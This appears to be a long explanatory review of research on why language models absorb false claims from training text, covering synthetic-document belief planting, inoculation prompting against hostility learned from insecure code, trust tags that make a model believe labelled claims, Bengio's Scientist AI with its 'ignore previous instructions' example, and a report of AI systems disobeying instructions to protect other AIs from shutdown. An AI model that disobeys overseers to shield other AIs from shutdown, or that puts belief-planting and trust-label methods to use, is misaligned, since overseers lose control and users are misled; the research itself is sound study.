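Apparent authority made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model treated the claims as true to about the same degree. This is compatible with Krasheninnikov's result, in which the effect was small even though the model had plenty of evidence that one source was usually wrong. In Slocum's experiment, thousands of documents agreed with one another, and none gave evidence that the institutions they cited were unreliable.

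Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same weakness in Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described a dentist who doesn't exist. Two further sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented things from 50 different fields. This is how often the trained models treated the content as false:

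| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a warning | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings before and after | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without a warning, edited training | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

On average, the warnings didn't help. The training loss may explain why. A warning is a few sentences long, and the rest of the document is the same with or without it. A model can predict that text by storing either "Sheeran won the race" or "some false documents describe Sheeran winning the race". Both lower the loss, and training seems to drift towards the first, which is simpler. Penman cites earlier work which found that models can reach a state consistent with the warning, but that further training eventually pushes them out of it.

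The last row of the table comes from a method that changes the training instead of the text. At each step of ordinary training, a program calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. Penman trained a small network, called Goggles, to edit that gradient. Goggles learned by comparing two versions of the model, one trained on the documents and one that answered questions with a prompt identifying the documents as fictional. It learned to edit the gradient so that the first version would answer like the second. It then worked on documents it had never processed, and the model's scores on general tests stayed about the same.

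Another version taught models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents to test whether a model would absorb false claims, instead of teaching that the documents were plain fiction. Models trained this way treated the content as false in 90% to 99% of answers. They also remembered the origin and mentioned it mainly when it was relevant. They mentioned it in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim about the dentist, in 10% of those that rejected Sheeran's victory, where the questions were more varied, and never in answers to neutral questions. So a model can store a text's origin and purpose along with its content, even though ordinary training on a labelled document doesn't make it do so.

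Penman tested the method on only one 8-billion-parameter model, training small add-on sets of parameters instead of the whole model. Each new message takes about 190 hours of computing on high-end chips to prepare, and the effect disappears if the later training uses a lower learning rate than Goggles was trained for. A more fundamental limitation is that Goggles marks whatever passes through it as fictional, so a person or another program must first decide which documents to send.

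Marking each record as an established fact or as something a source said, as Bengio and colleagues propose with epistemic contextualization, may therefore not be enough on its own to change what a model believes.

### Corrections, and labels that a model obeys

A correction has more effect than a warning because it gives the model different words to predict. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers and paired each with its correction. They mixed these pairs with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers and fine-tuned four small models on the mixture. The average TruthfulQA score rose from 40% to 53%, and the models rejected 76% of 200 false claims they hadn't trained on, up from 46%.

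The training partly carried over to new subjects. Models that saw only corrections about health rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political claims. But Raza and colleagues report no test of how often the models rejected true claims. A model that rejected everything would score 100%, so some of the gain could come from the models rejecting more claims overall, whether true or false. Raza and colleagues leave this question to future work.

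Models can also learn to believe claims that carry a certain label. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, and put each claim in a special "facts" tag ahead of the documents that assumed it. When they put new false claims in the tag, the model answered as if a new claim were its own knowledge, without mentioning the tag, 65% of the time after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. On a measure of the model's internal activity, the new claims no longer registered as false.

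Sutradhar and Roger want this ability for safety tests, where it can be useful for a model to believe something untrue about its situation. They also found that the model abandoned these beliefs under pressure from users more easily than beliefs from ordinary training on a single claim. Still, the experiment shows a danger in trust labels. If a model learns that text with a certain mark is true, anyone who can add the mark can make it believe things.

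### Giving a reason for bad examples

In experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training models on code with hidden security holes made them hostile in general. This did not happen when the users in the training data asked for the holes and explained that they needed the code for a class on computer security.

A vigilant reader would draw the same distinction. Suppose 1 programmer in 100 is malicious, and that malicious programmers put a security hole in half of their programs while decent ones do so by accident in 1% of theirs. After the reader sees one insecure program, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises from 1% to 34%. After a second from the same programmer, it reaches 96%. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer will supply it, so the probability stays at 1% however many programs the reader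 sees.

Researchers have since turned this into a training technique called inoculation prompting. If some training examples show bad behaviour, the developer adds an instruction that asks for it, then removes the instruction after training. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models were trained on insecure code preceded by an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil. When tested without the instruction, they didn't show the wider hostility. Although the training openly connected the assistant with evil, the examples showed only how an assistant behaves when told to be evil, so they gave the models little reason to change how they behave the rest of the time.

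There is a simpler explanation than the model inferring why the bad examples exist. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, sketches it mathematically. Training changes a model only as far as its behaviour falls short of the examples. Suppose every example is insecure, and the model writes insecure code 5% of the time by default but 80% of the time when the prompt asks for it. Including that instruction in training reduces the gap that training has to close from 95 percentage points to 20, so the model changes less and has less to carry over to other situations.

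This account predicts that an instruction works better the more bad behaviour it produces before training, and the paper reports that pattern. Developers can therefore compare instructions without training a model on each. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Among ten rewordings of one instruction, asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked best.

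Inoculated models also keep what they learned. In the evil-assistant experiment, the hostility came back when the researchers later told the models "You are evil". It also came back to some degree with "You write insecure code", and even with "You write secure code". A person who understood that the examples came from an assistant ordered to be evil would have no reason to turn hostile when asked for secure code. The models seem to have linked the hostility partly to writing code, which looks more like association than an understanding of purpose.

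Slocum and colleagues found that a reason can protect factual beliefs too, under narrow conditions. They trained the model on conversations that assumed a false claim, with an instruction saying that the claim was false and the model must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer showed any belief in the claim. The instruction repeated the false story, which might have left the model nothing to learn, but this does not seem to explain the result, because the longer notice on their documents also summarised the story and failed to protect the model. An instruction to pretend gave only partial protection when it was placed at the top of documents instead of conversations.

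Telling a model that behaviour is wrong doesn't have the same effect as telling it that the user asked for the behaviour. Penman cites a finding by Harry Mayne and colleagues that models trained on examples of misbehaviour marked as forbidden adopted it almost as often as models trained on the same examples unmarked. Saying that the user asked for the misbehaviour explains why the assistant does it, which marking it as forbidden doesn't.

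So far, stating a reason has worked best when it was part of an instruction to the assistant and explained the assistant's own replies. Notices have mostly failed on documents that somebody else wrote, and the seller's page is one of those. These experiments also supply the reason, so they don't test whether the model would look for one by itself.

### Writing out the author's thoughts

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called GPT-4 "humanity's butterfly", explaining that caterpillars extract nutrients that become butterflies, and that people have extracted billions of pieces of understanding. To follow the comparison, readers need to know that GPT-4 learned from a vast body of human writing, which he left unsaid. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* that most writing is compressed in this way, and that a model would learn more from it by first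 reconstructing the missing thinking.

They treat the thoughts behind a text $X$ as a latent variable $Z$, itself written in ordinary language, and train the model on the two together:

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$$

The model also learns a distribution $q(Z \mid X)$ for inferring the thoughts from the text. Both tasks can be trained as next-token prediction. For each passage, a coin flip determines whether the thoughts go before the text, which trains the model to write from thoughts, or after it, which trains the model to infer them. Special markers separate the thoughts from the author's own text.

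Since web pages don't come with their authors' thoughts, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write them, by asking it for the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages with these thoughts added. They tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K, which has school word problems. All the versions in this table had the same training budget of 8 billion tokens:

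| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages throughout | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini rewrote to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with separate thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained with added thoughts did better than one trained on far more human writing. But the thoughts also contain some of GPT-4o-mini's mathematical knowledge, which is much greater than TinyLlama's. As a rough measure of how much this helped, the third row shows that pages rewritten with reasoning by the same teacher account for more than two-thirds of the gain on MATH over repeated pages. The rest came from keeping the thoughts separate and pairing them with the text, which made more difference on the word problems.

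To find out whether a model could improve without a stronger teacher at every step, Ruan and colleagues used a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden thoughts and training on the guesses. For each passage, the model proposes four possible thoughts. Each gets a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible on its own and makes the text likely. Dividing by $q$ corrects for thoughts the model proposes too often. The program then picks one of the four thoughts at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and adds it to the training text. The next version of the model trains on the result and proposes the next thoughts.

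The weights also have a precise connection to ordinary prediction. With $K$ proposals,

$$\log p(X) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\right]$$

The left side is the log-probability that the model gives to the text after averaging over all possible thoughts. There are too many thoughts to compute that average directly. The right side is an estimate that, on average, never exceeds the left side and gets closer to it as $K$ grows. Inferring thoughts is therefore still a way of predicting text, but it uses more computation for each sentence.

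To start the procedure, Ruan and colleagues needed GPT-4o-mini to write thoughts for 240 million tokens. The model then wrote its own thoughts for 1.92 billion tokens, and the researchers trained a fresh copy on them in each round. Scores on MATH rose for at least three rounds and beat those of models trained on the bare text. On GSM8K, most of the improvement came by the second round. The experiments used one small model and mathematical text, where good reasoning is easy to recognise, so they don't show how well the method works on advertisements.

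The formula would accept motives as readily as mathematical steps. Suppose the model proposes two thoughts behind "Nine out of ten users felt better", each equally often, and gives them these invented probabilities:

| Possible thought | How plausible it is beforehand | Chance that it leads to this sentence | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll report what our trial found." | 10% | 1% | 25% |
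| "I need a figure that sells pills." | 5% | 6% | 75% |

The honest thought is more common, but someone with a trial to report would rarely choose this sentence, so the sales motive wins.

Ruan and colleagues asked instead for the knowledge and reasoning that support each claim. This suits a mathematics page, because its author usually wants to explain something, but the same request could do harm on the seller's page. A capable model asked for the reasoning behind "this pill improves memory" might write a better argument for the pill than the seller had, and then be trained on it.

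Asking for motives as well would help only if the model proposed the right ones, and current models tend to propose kind motives first. The weights can't correct for a motive that isn't among the four proposals. They are also higher for motives that make the sentence more likely, so they may not distinguish a cynical seller from one who believes in the pill, since both might write exactly the same sentence.

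## What would a system look like that explains claims instead of imitating them?

A model trained on text with added sources, purposes or thoughts still has to predict what comes next. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to change that task. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and treat what people write as evidence to be explained.

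*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the system as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. The system would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Scientists could use it for research. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

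LawZero compares the core of its Scientist AI to a network of theories that users can question. Despite the system's name, it isn't meant to be an artificial person who does science. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that a perfect copy of a human scientist would have that scientist's biases and loyalties and might well flatter people.

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It divides the work between a Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true, and an Explainer, which generates statements worth considering.

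### From text to records

Scientist AI would never train on raw web pages. A program would first turn each source into records, a step that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. Every record takes one of two forms:

- A factual observation states a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or something that somebody has proved.
- A communication act states that a named source said something, with details such as where and when.

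Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society, which claims in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². A language model would train on that sentence as it stands. Scientist AI would get a record that the Society made this claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false, so a dataset built from myths and advertisements can consist entirely of true records. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a latent variable that the system has to infer.

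The program would record most text as communication acts, because it has to use that form unless it has a measurement, a computation or a proof. The supplement seller's sentence would become something like "The seller's product page stated on 3 March 2026: Nine out of ten users felt better."

Bengio and colleagues expect this format to give some protection against planted text. A false comment on a web page would count only as evidence that somebody posted it. The system would treat a hidden instruction on a page, such as "ignore previous instructions", as something a source wrote and not as a command. They accept that an attacker could still do damage by distorting the training data as a whole or attacking the program that writes the records.

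### A probability for every statement

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, the probability that the statement is true in that context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $D_n$ stands for the $n$ records in the training data and $P_0$ for the prior, the probabilities before any records come in. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior, such as one that favours simple accounts of how the world works. Training then minimises a loss $J$ that reaches zero only at the target:

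$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n$$

The loss $J$ would be lowest when the probability matches the evidence, which might put the knuckle myth at 1% however many people repeat it. This is the main difference from next-token prediction, which rewards a 60% probability for the myth if 60% of texts repeat it.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on the effects those answers would have. Honest answers can still be wrong, because the data may be thin, the prior may be poor, and the network can only approximate the posterior, which nobody can calculate exactly for questions about the real world. Bengio and colleagues list the conditions that $J$ must meet but do not specify its formula.

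### Statements that explain other statements

The Predictor can answer a question directly, which Bengio and colleagues liken to fast, intuitive thinking. It can also answer more slowly, by going through possible explanations. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes these explanations as statements in ordinary language, but only the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

Whenever a record shows somebody making a claim, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. For the Flat Earth Society's record, the Predictor therefore has to give a probability that the Earth really is accelerating upward. The Explainer might also propose that the Society's members believe the Earth is flat and need to explain why objects fall. Either explanation would make the Society's claim unsurprising. But measurements show that objects fall slightly faster near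 the poles than at the equator, which doesn't fit a flat Earth accelerating evenly upward.

These latent statements matter most during training. If the Predictor were trained only on what it observes, it would be trained almost entirely on statements of the form "somebody said this". With latent statements, the probability it assigns to a record depends partly on the probabilities it assigns to the explanations. When the explanations predict the records badly, training adjusts the probabilities of the explanations too. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true, even on subjects where nobody has supplied the answers.

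The probability assigned to each latent statement also has to fit many records at once. Whether the memory pill works affects what trial reports, customer complaints and product pages are likely to contain. A probability that fit only the product pages would make the trial reports hard to explain.

### The seller's sentence in the pipeline

Suppose a user asks whether the pill improves memory, and the only record about it comes from the seller's page. The system would then work with statements like these:

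| Statement | How it gets in |
|---|---|
| The seller's page stated, "Nine out of ten users felt better" | Observed |
| Nine out of ten users felt better | Required, because the page asserts it |
| The seller has a controlled trial that found a benefit | Only if the Explainer proposes it |
| The seller chose this figure because it brings in orders | Only if the Explainer proposes it |
| The pill improves memory | The user asked about it |

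Take the statement about a controlled trial and call it $z$. The page mentions no such trial, so suppose the Predictor gives $z$ a probability of only 5%. It also judges that the pill has an 80% chance of working if there is such a trial and a 20% chance if there isn't. The probability that the pill works is then

$$Q(z)\,Q(y \mid z) + Q(\neg z)\,Q(y \mid \neg z) = 0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 23\%$$

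A full system would average over many sets of statements. If the Predictor's quick answer had been 30%, it would contradict the 23%, and training penalises such contradictions. The user could also see the statements behind the 23%, including the missing trial.

Before releasing the number, the system checks it with a guardrail. The system's designers have to name the harm they want to prevent, such as people giving up a prescribed medicine. The Predictor estimates the probability of that harm if the system releases the number and if it doesn't. The guardrail compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. An increase in risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70. If the increase reaches a limit set by the designers, the system withholds the number.

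The rule about asserted claims helps less with this sentence than with the Flat Earth claim, because the page only implies that the pill works. In this example, the system considers whether the pill works because the user asked. During training, the Explainer would have to raise that question itself, and also suggest that the control group is missing and that the seller wants orders. So the rule guarantees practice on false claims, but not on true claims that mislead.

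### Would someone say it, or is it true?

The central distinction in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said that users of ordinary language models can ask only how a person, or a persona they choose, would respond.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a university now reports a controlled trial in which the pill did no better than a dummy pill. Such a report might have a 5% chance of appearing if the pill works and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The probability that the pill works then falls from 23% to about 2%. With the earlier figures for sellers and informed reviewers, the Predictor would answer:

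| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would a seller's page conclude that the pill works? | 95% |
| Would an informed reviewer's page conclude that it works? | 5% |
| Does the pill work? | 2% |

A hundred more pages from sellers would leave the last figure at 2%, if sellers write the same pages whether or not the pill works. But the extra pages would make a next-token predictor more likely to repeat the false claim.

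Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that current models don't say the Earth is flat just because some people do. Bengio agreed, except when the model is playing someone who believes it, but thought that models still repeat errors and prejudices that most people share. This complaint is narrower than saying models repeat whatever they read often. It fits the knuckle example, where the myth appears more often than the truth, better than it fits fringe beliefs that most text contradicts.

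### Next-word prediction as a special case

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that judges statements would still have the information a language model needs to write, because contextualization adds details to the training text without removing any.

Their argument turns the next word into a statement that is true or false. Suppose the seller's page begins "Nine out of ten users felt", and the Predictor gives these probabilities for the rest of the sentence:

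| Rest of the sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| "better." | 45% |
| "better within two weeks." | 25% |
| "better or got their money back." | 10% |
| Anything that starts with another word | 20% |

The statement "the next word on the page is 'better'" is true if any of the first three endings is right, so its probability is 80%. Calculating this probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token) gives the same kind of prediction a language model makes.

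If the argument is right, developers could get judgments about truth without giving up the abilities that come from prediction. But Bengio and colleagues call this an engineering requirement and haven't shown that any training method meets it. Assigning the right probability to every ending would also be at least as hard as ordinary prediction.

With the same construction, Scientist AI could still imitate people. A program that repeatedly picked a likely next word would produce ordinary human-sounding text, including false claims. But users would no longer have to rely on such text to find out what is true.

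### Human goals as something to explain

LawZero is building the system mainly for safety. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio points out that people wrote the training text while pursuing goals, so a model that imitates the text also reproduces patterns that carry those goals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours about AI systems that had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He suspects that imitation is partly responsible, because people often protect others like themselves and it isn't clear how doing so would help a system earn rewards. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

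In Scientist AI's training data, a line such as "Please don't switch me off" would become a record that a particular character or person said it. Training would reward the Predictor for finding a good explanation, perhaps that the speaker wants to survive. The Predictor would need to understand that wish in detail, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it wouldn't have to adopt it, just as a climate model can predict a storm without wanting one.

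Bengio and colleagues also want to rule out any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers. They would reward the Predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of past records. If it were instead rewarded for forecasts that came true, it could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. Bengio's extreme example is an AI that gets everyone killed because a world without people is more predictable. The researchers call a Predictor without such incentives "disinterested".

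Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a chosen harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The bound is $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a Predictor screening messages for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be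 $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a network that misjudges one message will probably misjudge similar ones, so the real chance could be far higher. Nobody can compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ in practice, and the bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

### Moral claims and fields without plain facts

Some philosophers think "Torture is wrong" is true or false in the same way as a claim about the world, while others think it expresses an attitude and is neither. Bengio and colleagues argue that sorting text into facts and claims doesn't require taking a side, because everyone can accept the record "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". The same method works for "Hello!", which makes no claim, and for "Red is the best color", which looks like a claim about the world but expresses a preference. They don't promise that the system would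 discover moral truths, and their argument for its accuracy covers only statements that have a definite truth value.

This reply settles how to store moral claims but not how to explain them. The Explainer must consider whether "Torture is wrong" is true if the sentence counts as a claim, but not if it counts as a preference. The program that writes the records therefore has to classify the sentence as one or the other, or leave the question open in some way that Bengio and colleagues don't specify. A sentence such as "This pill is worth every penny" on the seller's page could raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

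A more practical worry is that the Predictor might learn to judge facts in mathematics but not learn what a plain statement of fact means in subjects such as politics, history and psychology, where almost every record is a communication act. Bengio and colleagues reply that the required truth statements give it practice on every subject where people make claims. Some subjects also have measurements that it can learn from directly.

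Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system needs some verified facts, mainly to teach it a form of language. Proofs and program outputs would teach it the difference between "this is so" and "somebody said this", and users could then ask about people and politics in the factual form. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, could imagine this working well or failing completely. Bengio expects that if it failed, the system would give uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0% and 100%.

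In politics, the Predictor could also become confident in widely repeated errors if the factual form came to mean "most sources agree that this is so". Bengio and colleagues hope that the Predictor will favor true statements because they explain more of the records, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They suggest asking about the same claim in both forms, rewording it, and checking whether the Predictor's answers to contradictory statements are compatible.

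### What nobody has built yet

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. Writing one would be hard, partly because text often spreads to sites that don't show who first wrote it, as text from Chinese state media does.

The program would also have to decide what counts as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a plain fact, though it isn't a single measurement, the output of a program or a mathematical proof. Elsewhere they say that scientific theories should be entered as communication acts, so that the system doesn't have to accept the current consensus. Somebody would have to decide when a theory is settled enough to be entered as a fact instead. Bengio doesn't expect a small percentage of wrong entries to matter much.

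The design also requires the Predictor to learn only from contextualized records, so it can't start from a language model trained on raw text. Training a large model from scratch is expensive. LawZero could fine-tune an existing model instead, but Bengio accepts that this would lose the mathematical guarantees.

Such experiments would still be informative. Models trained on documents labelled as false often came to believe them anyway, but those models were learning to predict the documents' text. Scientist AI would combine the labels with a different loss, and fine-tuning could show whether that combination prevents the false beliefs.

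Bengio told 80,000 Hours, before the July paper came out, that LawZero planned both kinds of experiment:

- Train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size and training data.
- Fine-tune a larger existing model, and measure whether deception falls as training continues.

LawZero had already found it hard to measure whether its new method makes a model less capable. Most openly available models scored worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in Scientist AI's score therefore wouldn't show that the method had made it less capable.

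According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. Bengio said in the interview that the organisation had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. A guardrail as capable as the model it checks would roughly double the computing needed, because developers would have to train two large models.

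Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as it is on paper. They also argue, in Wiblin's summary, that frontier AI advances so fast and costs so much to match that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents.

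A Predictor could become part of an agent. A program could use it to estimate which action is most likely to achieve a goal, and then take that action. Bengio wants to build agents this way, using the same network to evaluate both the actions and their risks. The July theorem doesn't cover such agents.

One outside study has tested current models for a property that Scientist AI's training aims to produce. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether seven models gave consistent answers when they reasoned through something hidden. In some questions, a model read reports about a claim from up to three sources, along with how often each source had been right before. In separate conversations, Potash asked how likely the claim was, how likely one source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if that source was careful or careless. The later answers combine into a second estimate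 of the claim, by the same formula as for the pill. Potash measured the gap between the two estimates in log-odds:

| Model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 |

For comparison, the gap between 30% and 23% in the pill example is 0.36. Each of the two best models gave answers that differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. These models had no Scientist AI training, so their results support the view that prediction and ordinary post-training can produce much of this consistency. The weaker models had the most trouble when the evidence was in words instead of numbers and the claim depended on several linked facts. Reasoning for longer didn't make models more consistent.

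Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates were off by 0.34 on average, about four times its gap. But in every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, so a developer could use the gaps to flag doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. Potash's questions also named the hidden fact the model had to consider, whereas a reader of the seller's page has to think of the missing control group without a prompt.

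## Can truth be recovered from claims when motives are hidden?

Potash's questions to the models included how often each source had been right before. Web pages rarely come with such a record. If only sellers have written about memory pills, a reader has to work out from their pages both which sellers are honest and which pills work.

An honest seller whose pill works will write that it improves memory, and so will a seller who profits from praising a useless pill. If the claim is equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' rule, reading it doesn't change the reader's odds between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different accounts of the world fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind can't show which one is correct.

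Suppose all sellers know whether their pills work. Honest sellers praise a pill only if it does, greedy sellers praise every pill, and 60% of product pages contain praise. Let $w$ be the share of pills that work and $g$ the share of sellers who are greedy, and suppose that greedy sellers are no more or less likely than honest ones to have a good pill. Then

$$w + (1-w)\,g = 0.6$$

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation, including these:

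| Pills that work | Greedy sellers | Chance that a praised pill works |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 0% | 60% | 0% |

Reading a million more pages would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but it wouldn't make any row more likely. A Bayesian reader still gets an answer, but it depends on her prior beliefs about pills and sellers. The same is true of any system that infers truth from claims, including ordinary language models and Scientist AI.

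### Goals can't be read off behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind about goals. They split a person into two hidden parts. The reward function $R$ says how much she values each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi$:

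$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. A seller who advertises her pills every day could fit all of these descriptions:

- She wants sales and pursues them sensibly.
- She wants to lose customers and gets every decision backwards.
- She wants nothing and simply behaves this way.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. The ambiguity also matters to anyone who tries to help her, because whatever they do, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some goal that fits her behaviour.

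Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible seller. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Describing the backwards seller takes little more than two extra minus signs, one for her goals and one for her planning, so she is about as simple as the sensible seller. The seller who wants nothing is probably simpler than either, since a realistic account of a person must include many details about her biases. That last claim rests on an informal argument, but the rest is proven for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

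The same double reversal works on claims. A page that praises a pill could come from an honest seller who believes in it or a dishonest one who doesn't, because reversing both the belief and the honesty leaves the page unchanged.

People constantly judge one another's motives, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

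The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned how much the result matters in practice. He noted that Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that a parent who plays chess with a young daughter may well try to lose and fail. An observer can't tell the two games apart without knowing how people feel about winning prizes and about their children.

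Armstrong thinks that language models have absorbed much of this knowledge from human writing. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when told that he had made a weak move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter when told that he had made the same move against her. Someone who repeated the test got similar answers from the post-trained version of GPT-3 but mostly unhelpful ones from the base model.

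This reply works well against absurd explanations, such as the seller who wants to lose customers, but is less help in choosing between plausible ones. Everyone knows that some sellers are honest and some aren't, but that isn't enough to work out whether a praised pill has a 33% or a 70% chance of working. People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Current models also tend to infer kinder motives than people do.

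### Estimating truth and reliability together

Statisticians and computer scientists have long worked on a version of the problem in which sources have no motives and differ only in accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rate of each person who compiles patient records, even when nobody knows the true answer for any patient. In 2007, an algorithm called TruthFinder applied a similar idea to websites that contradict one another.

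*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle that truth discovery methods share. A source is reliable if it often gives true information, and information is probably true if reliable sources give it. Since each depends on the other, a program guesses either how reliable the sources are or which information is true, uses that guess to estimate the other, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

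Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate this with sources that disagree about where five database researchers work:

| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

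Source A is right about everyone. A majority vote gets four researchers right but ties on Carey.

In their model, a source with accuracy $A$ gives the true employer with probability $A$ and each of $n$ false ones with probability $(1-A)/n$. The probability that an employer $v$ is the true one is then

$$P(v) \propto \prod_{\text{sources that give } v} \frac{nA}{1-A}$$

If $n = 5$ and we initially assume that every source is 80% accurate, each source contributes a factor of 20. For DeWitt, Microsoft has two sources and so a weight of 400, Wisconsin has a weight of 20, and the four employers that no source named have a weight of 1 each. The probability of Microsoft is therefore 400/424, or 94%. The three employers named for Carey get 32% each.

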